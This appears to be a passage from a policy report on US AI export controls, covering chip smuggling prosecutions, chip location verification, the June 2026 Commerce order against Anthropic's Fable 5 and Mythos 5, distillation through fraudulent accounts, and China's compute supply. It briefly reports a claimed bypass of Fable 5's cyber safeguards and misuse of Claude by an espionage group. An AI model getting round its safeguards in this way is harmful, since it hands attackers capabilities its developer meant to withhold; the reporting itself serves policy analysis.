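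Customs records can be used to look for smuggling without relying on press reports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but so might ordinary differences in bookkeeping. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries often record where they went first, so a server made in Malaysia and shipped through a third port could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

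Documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the total.

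Nvidia takes the opposite view. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company called the known diversion negligible beside the computing capacity China already has. Nvidia profits from every chip it sells, whoever ends up with it, and tracking rules would add to its costs. Its claim is also hard to reconcile with the allegations Epoch counted, which involve computing capacity equal to about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself. Nvidia's claim would be right only if the two largest cases turned out to be mostly false.

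### What prosecutors have alleged

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with exporting Nvidia chips, including H100s, without licences. GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips* values the exports at tens of millions of dollars and dates them from October 2022 to July 2025. If the allegation is right, they began in the same month as the first chip controls and continued for nearly three years.

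A much larger case followed in March 2026, when the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men with ties to Super Micro over servers assembled in the United States (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). One of the men was still a fugitive. Epoch AI puts the value of the servers that went to an intermediary company at $2.5 billion, but notes that prosecutors specifically traced only $510 million worth to China.

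The FBI's investigation of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian company, led to its owner's arrest on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes three charges over servers that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Earthmade placed one order for 27 H100 servers, for about $7.6 million, and that a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Investigators had bank records and emails but nothing from the chips themselves, and the arrest came about two years after the last alleged shipments.

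Company checks sometimes work. In a separate case from March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of trying to order 750 servers for about $170 million through companies in Thailand. The purchases had failed by February 2024, and The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted the authorities. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said this showed its checks worked well. They did in this case, but a company can't count the attempts it doesn't notice.

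### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia within about two years. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced Megaspeed to an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming firm. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the basis for the suspicion that chips went to China, but it does not show where they are.

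The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, on 16 November 2026. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* gives their chronology. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department has announced charges.

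Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful. According to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, Singapore's police found too little evidence that its former chief executive had made false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. The legal position is also less clear than the press coverage suggests, because renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was widely thought lawful before November 2026. The case may therefore depend on whether chips physically moved to China.

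Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 15 November that his department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Investigators can have good reasons to wait, since cutting off a suspect also alerts it, but Commerce has not publicly explained why about a year passed between its first suspicions and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that he had lied about what he knew of chip diversion.

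### Inspections and customer records

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with a list. Avellar and Grunewald rate this highly effective but too expensive for routine use. The check also requires a reliable list. BIS's records show what companies have shipped over the years, which may differ from what should be in a particular building today.

Inspectors who visit in person can be deceived as well. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment actually runs. They also propose that BIS pick chips at random and require owners to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or trade office within a day or two. Data centres already replace failed chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in one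 study of 1,056 Nvidia processors, so removing a small sample should cause little disruption.

Customer records can reveal suspicious buyers before a sale, such as a company with hidden Chinese owners or one whose order is far too large for its business. The November 2026 rule requires sellers to obtain more of these records, but the records cannot show what an apparently genuine buyer does with the chips a year later.

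BIS has little money for enforcement. In 2025 CNAS put the bureau's enforcement budget at $55 million and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, compared with $191 million in 2025, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still be too little.

BIS also depends on other governments. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport. The shipment was falsely described and bound for another Asian country, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

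### How a chip's reply time limits its distance

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took. Then:

**greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2**

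The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in ordinary optical fibre, so each millisecond of reply time allows at most 150 kilometres of distance, or 100 over fibre.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be just across the water in Johor, Malaysia. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

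| Reply time | Greatest distance over fibre | Greatest distance at light speed | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 6 milliseconds | 600 km | 900 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Not over ordinary fibre |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Possibly |

A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect a congested network, which might make a chip in Johor take 25 milliseconds to answer. The verifier has to accept some slow replies to avoid accusing honest owners, and every extra millisecond it allows adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty about the chip's location.

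*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated the problem for chips that reply over a mobile network. On ordinary 5G, the allowance was about 39 milliseconds, or nearly 4,000 kilometres, which is too much to tell Malaysia from China. With a radio built into the chip's package and a faster type of 5G connection, it fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. Nobody has built this system, and it would not help with chips already in use.

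A simpler version over the internet is closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even a perfect measurement would leave several things unproved:

- It does not identify the user. A chip in Johor passes the test even if a company in Beijing rents it.
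- It reveals nothing about a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip must be running and connected to reply.
- Silence is ambiguous. The chip may be broken, switched off or in China, and someone has to go and look.
- The result is only as trustworthy as the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location.

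The method is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. If 900 of a data centre's 1,000 chips reply promptly and the rest have not replied for a month, BIS can ask about those 100 by serial number.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, can already do part of this. It lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to use it, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove software it runs itself. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology.

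In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the company's announcement in November makes it more plausible.

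The bill would require location checks for exported AI chips and make manufacturers report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in the annual defence bill without the administration's endorsement. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last committee chairman who had to consent agreed on 3 December to keep it in the defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

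The act's effect would depend on how the Commerce Department applies it. Infobae reports that the act would allow inspections and sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. A sworn statement can be false, just as an end-user certificate can. The act also would not disable a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced processor to confirm a valid licence before going online.

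BIS can act without waiting for Congress by making regular proof of a chip's location a condition of export licences, as CNAS suggested in 2025. Chip exports to Malaysia and Singapore now also need a licence.

### Do the penalties deter smugglers?

The deterrence inequality from the first section, **sG − pC < V**, applies to smugglers as well as states. For a smuggler, *G* is the profit, *s* is the chance of delivering the goods, *p* is the chance of being punished, *C* is the loss from being punished, and *V* is the value of staying honest.

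Epoch's table of cases includes a dealer who reportedly sold servers with a list price of about $50 million for $103 million, so *G* is roughly $53 million before expenses. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, here $206 million. The other figures below are assumptions. *V* is zero, as it might be for a shell company with no other business. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

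| Case | sG − pC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.9, *p* = 0.10, full fine | 47.7 − 20.6 = 27.1 | Smuggles |
| *p* rises to 0.25 | 47.7 − 51.5 = −3.8 | Holds back |
| *p* = 0.25, but BIS can collect only 50 | 47.7 − 12.5 = 35.2 | Smuggles |
| *p* = 0.10, full fine, but *s* falls to 0.3 | 15.9 − 20.6 = −4.7 | Holds back |

The maximum fine would therefore be large enough to deter smugglers if they expected to be caught about a quarter of the time and had the money to pay. Both conditions are doubtful. Epoch assumes that 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light, and a smaller share ends in punishment. The government counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. A company with no assets in the United States may never pay the fine.

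The threat of prison changes the calculation for people American police can arrest, but it matters much less to a broker in China. The owner of Earthmade faces up to 20 years on each of two counts and up to 10 on the third if a jury convicts him. Large companies have a high *V* because BIS can cut off their legitimate business.

Smugglers who ship repeatedly are also more likely to be caught. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each time, someone who makes ten independent shipments has a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and investigators can then uncover the earlier shipments. Better tracing would raise the chance of detecting each shipment by linking a missing chip to its first buyer, and rewards for informants would raise it too. In May 2026 the Senate passed and sent to the House a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines they help BIS collect,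 according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

There is no good evidence yet that smuggling has fallen. Epoch's median estimate rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, though the ranges overlap heavily, and most of the large prosecutions came later. Licences for South-East Asia should now make delivery harder. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments to China in November 2026, after sales of $2.4 billion in a single quarter. Chinese buyers who lost that supply may now pay smugglers more.

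## Can the United States control who uses its AI models?

A developer can provide an AI model in two ways. It can hand over the model weights, which the recipient runs on its own chips, or it can keep the weights and host the model on servers that answer customers' requests over the internet. A company that hosts a model can turn customers away, keep records of what each account does, and switch the model off, but it can't do any of this with a copy of the weights in someone else's data centre.

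The US government has tried to restrict both the transfer of weights and the use of hosted models, and developers have their own rules about whom they serve.

| Restriction | Who sets it | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal control of weights | BIS | Sending a closed model's weights abroad | Issued January 2025, never enforced, removed November 2026 |
| Legal control of hosted access | Commerce Department | Letting foreign nationals use a model on the developer's servers | Imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 and lifted the same month |
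| Company rules | Each developer | Customers from certain countries or with certain owners; dangerous uses | In force, and different at each company |

### The weights control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, better known for its chip licences, also contained the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models, those whose weights are not published, if they were trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take roughly three months to perform that many operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe that any model had yet reached the threshold, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

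The control did not apply to published weights, or to a closed model that took fewer operations to train than the largest open-weight model. A company could also adapt an open-weight model and keep the result private without falling under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. The examples below are invented, with training measured in units of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

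| Model | Largest open-weight model | Would the control apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 3 units | 0.5 units | Yes |
| Closed, 3 units | 4 units | No, because a larger model is public |
| Open-weight, 5 units | 5 units | No, because its weights are public |
| Closed, made by adding 0.3 units to an open-weight model of 4 | 4 units | No, because the addition is under 10 per cent |

The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a larger model. A Chinese laboratory could have freed American companies from the control by publishing a large enough model.

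According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policies, the rule also made model weights subject to the EAR if a foreign developer trained them abroad on chips subject to the EAR. Exports of weights needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have presumed denial outside a list of 18 close allies. A developer that wants to serve customers from a data centre in Singapore has to put a copy of the weights there, so the control would have affected where American companies could host their best models, but it did not restrict the use of hosted models.

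Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The control stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed the legal category for model weights along with most of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

Its removal probably changed little in practice. Developers of closed models guard their weights for commercial reasons, and a licence requirement doesn't stop theft. But with a published threshold, companies at least know in advance which models the government worries about. In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided to restrict two models, and their developer learned of the decision from a letter.

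### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model that it had blocked from performing cybersecurity tasks. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

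The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026), because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's own country. Online services seldom know their customers' nationalities, so Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. It disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its less powerful models available.

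#### The legal grounds

BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
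- Section 744.22 of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepted that the second ground had some factual basis, given the models' reported ability to attack computer systems. A military intelligence service could use such a model to find unknown flaws in foreign networks. But the firm found no precedent for using that ground to require licences for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

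The order was also the first in which the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before the word could have referred to today's AI models. In the letter, the department also treated use over the internet as a release of technology, contrary to BIS's opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

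This objection is stronger here than against the November rule on rented chips. The government can argue that a chip rule controls a physical object that someone ships, but when a customer in Toronto uses a model in Virginia, only the answers cross the border. The best reply is that an answer can be dangerous, for example if it contains working attack code. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of the letter based on this idea, in which BIS wanted to control what these models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

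#### The dispute over the safeguards

The government did not publicly explain its concern. According to public reports summarized by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and access the model's full cyber capabilities. These included finding previously unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It supported a legal power to block unsafe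 releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and warned that applying the directive's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Anthropic is right that defenders ask models to find and fix software flaws every day. Its claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new is harder to check, and the company had a great deal at stake because it had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts Anthropic's earlier claim that an early version of its strongest model could find serious flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers without help. Anthropic had also acknowledged that someone would probably find a broad way around Fable's safeguards eventually. An official who believed both statements had reason to take even a narrow bypass seriously, but that does not explain why the order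 covered the whole world or came without written evidence.

#### How the order ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which far more people used.

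The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

By then Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had asked a court to strike down the order as beyond the government's powers. With the restrictions gone, the court may have little left to decide, so the department's claim that it can control access to a hosted model may remain untested until the department restricts access again.

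#### The cost to allied users

Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes businesses that had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

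The order may also have worked against its purpose. Allied hospitals and power companies face many of the same Chinese and Russian hackers as American ones, and a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also help these organizations find them first. The immediate harm to their security was probably small, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, but the loss of trust may last longer. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares the case with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to block it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

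The order also left American companies with a practical problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI tools' users. A company that could do this would not have to shut everyone out under a similar order, but it would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people.

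### Whom the companies refuse to serve

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve. The ban covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, as the chip rules do. Anthropic says that cutting off Chinese-linked companies cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

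AI companies' own rules about who may use their models can change faster than a regulation and don't depend on what counts as an export. But a company can drop them when they become expensive, and a customer who breaks them usually risks only losing the account. As with the paperwork for chips, a buyer can hide behind a reseller or a front company, and it can also disguise its location online. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025 used Claude even though Anthropic did not serve China.

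A company that hosts a model can make up for some of this by monitoring how customers behave. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Chip sellers cannot do this because a chip does not send its manufacturer a record of what it has computed.

Developers also release dangerous capabilities in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had similar tools. It later released much of the same model to the public as Fable 5, with the cyber functions blocked, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted users. Staged release helps defenders only if they repair flaws quickly, and *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations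 can fix them.

The government now helps choose these customers. On the day Mythos 5 received its partial exemption, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. The company called this a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between the government and developers before the release of new models, but a developer that had just seen the Anthropic shutdown might not have felt entirely free to decline.

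### Distillation

Distillation can copy some of a hosted model's skill without access to its weights, at a fraction of the original cost. A developer collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model, usually called the student, to produce similar ones. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts. That definition is too narrow, because developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

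In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. It alleged they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress earlier that month.

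Chinese officials have called accusations of this kind groundless. DeepSeek had already answered an earlier accusation in material published with a paper in *Nature* in 2025. It wrote that its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such answers at the end of that training. This explanation is plausible because the web is full of such text, but it does not address the alleged exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot check that allegation because Anthropic holds the account records.

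#### How much could 16 million exchanges teach a model?

If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace the basic training that uses most of the chips.

Distillation could still matter a good deal later in training, when developers teach a model to reason, write software and use tools. DeepSeek improved several smaller open-weight models with about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a useful supplement and 13 million would be a very large collection, though their value would depend on the questions asked. The figures support the claim that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up, but they don't show that it accounts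 for most of what those developers have achieved.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the stronger claim because Chinese rivals sell similar services at lower prices. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company was urging tighter export controls because those rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

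#### Penalties and technical defences

Copying a model's answers is often called theft, but the law is less clear. The US Copyright Office holds that text written entirely by a machine has no copyright, so a company that copies those answers may have broken only the terms of service. American companies also train on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This makes it harder for American companies to argue that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself, though it does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

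The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have the government identify foreign organisations that copy closed American models in this way and expose them to sanctions. It had not become law by 15 November 2026, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it. Eastland reported that three China bills were likely to pass with the defence bill, but those concern chips and chipmaking equipment. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal from October, under which the government would help companies defend themselves.

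The US government does not appear to have followed up with sanctions for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, and Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later.

A listing might not deter Chinese developers much, because they already cannot buy the best American chips and so have less to lose (*C* in the deterrence inequality). Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and has kept publishing capable open-weight models. The threat would do more to deter a company that still hoped to buy licensed H200s or sell its services to American customers.

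For now, the companies rely mainly on their own defences. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in ways that could expose the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. A company hosting a model can also look for coordinated accounts that ask similar questions. These measures make distillation harder, but they cannot end it as long as the company sells answers to the public, because honest customers may ask the same questions as people trying to copy the model.

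### What open-weight models put beyond control

All of these restrictions depend on users having nothing comparable to turn to when they lose access to an American hosted model. Open-weight models make that less certain. Once copies of a model are on computers in many countries, no government or company can recall them. The people running those copies have no account that a developer could close, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

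The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free software that used them, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison is imperfect because a few people can write encryption software that runs on any home computer, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. The supply of new open-weight models therefore depends on a small number of laboratories.

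Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which British and American government testers found well behind the best closed models in developing cyberattacks, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could store the model, or 18 if engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte. The November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies, enough for about 20 uncompressed copies, or somewhat fewer because the chips also need memory to run the model. A chip shortage would limit how many people or tasks the model could serve, but it would hardly keep a government from running it.

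The best argument for access controls is that they still give defenders time. The most dangerous capabilities have appeared first in closed models, and attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders repair before open-weight models can find it. On this view, keeping Mythos 5 from a hostile intelligence service is worthwhile even if an equivalent will be free to download some months later. The argument holds as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones and defenders use the delay well. Distillation tends to shorten the delay, because a laboratory that trains a model on a closed model's answers may then publish the new model's weights.

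*Sovereign by necessity?* cites analysts who think China might restrict its developers' publication of future models, for example after someone used one against Chinese interests. That would slow the spread of new capabilities, but the United States does not control the decision.

Zhou describes an American response of technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors, with no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Promoting American open models may win users away from Moonshot and Alibaba, but it gives up control over who uses them, because a laboratory in Tehran can download an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one.

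## Have the controls slowed China's AI?

The controls could affect how much compute China has, how good its models are, and how its armed forces use AI. They could affect one of these without affecting the others to the same degree. A country short of chips might still train a model close to the best American ones but lack the chips to run it for many customers. Its armed forces might be unaffected if they need only a small share of the country's chips.

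### How much compute does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had supplied, then used company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates to divide them among owners. China's share had shrunk because American companies were adding chips faster. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total.

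Other methods give higher shares, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made, by processing power, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips | About 8% |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production data | About 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by electricity use | About 11% |
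| An older estimate, quoted in November 2025 | About 15% |

The second row adds the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world total. The customs figure comes from a tool Epoch AI released in October 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes the 11 per cent from Epoch's ownership data but measures chips in gigawatts, which overstates China's share if its chips use more power for the same work. The ownership and customs figures both leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so they understate the compute available to those companies.

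China's own figures roughly agree with Epoch's estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official count for June 2025 as 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second, and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 quintillion for the end of that year. Divided by the speed of an H100, the forecast is equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s. Epoch's 5 per cent of a world total of about 20 million is about 1 million. Counts of individual data centres are less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese counts as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

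### What limits Huawei?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and in 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 per cent as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches 6 per cent.

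Epoch worked out Huawei's output from the memory available to it, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently its scarcest part.

| Ascend chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can make in quantity |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

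Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 memory control took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The control therefore had little visible effect for almost two years. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, Epoch thinks Huawei's compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The weakest part of the estimate is the figures for smuggled memory, which Epoch calls highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

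The other limit is fabrication. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's processors without the most advanced lithography machines, which ASML has never sold to China. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

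**share of working dies = e<sup>−(defects per mm² × area in mm²)</sup>**

If 70 per cent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, then with the same density of defects about 35 per cent of dies would work at 400 square millimetres, 18 per cent at 665 and 12 per cent at 800. Epoch thinks this fall in yield is why Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. TSMC had made many of the larger dies, and Huawei obtained those through an intermediary despite the controls.

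Limits on memory and chip fabrication compound each other. Counting only output that Chinese HBM can support, Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its total compute is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Chinese factories should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips should widen the gap in compute per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving Nvidia with about 100 times as much total compute. More Chinese memory would therefore narrow the compute gap less than the memory gap.

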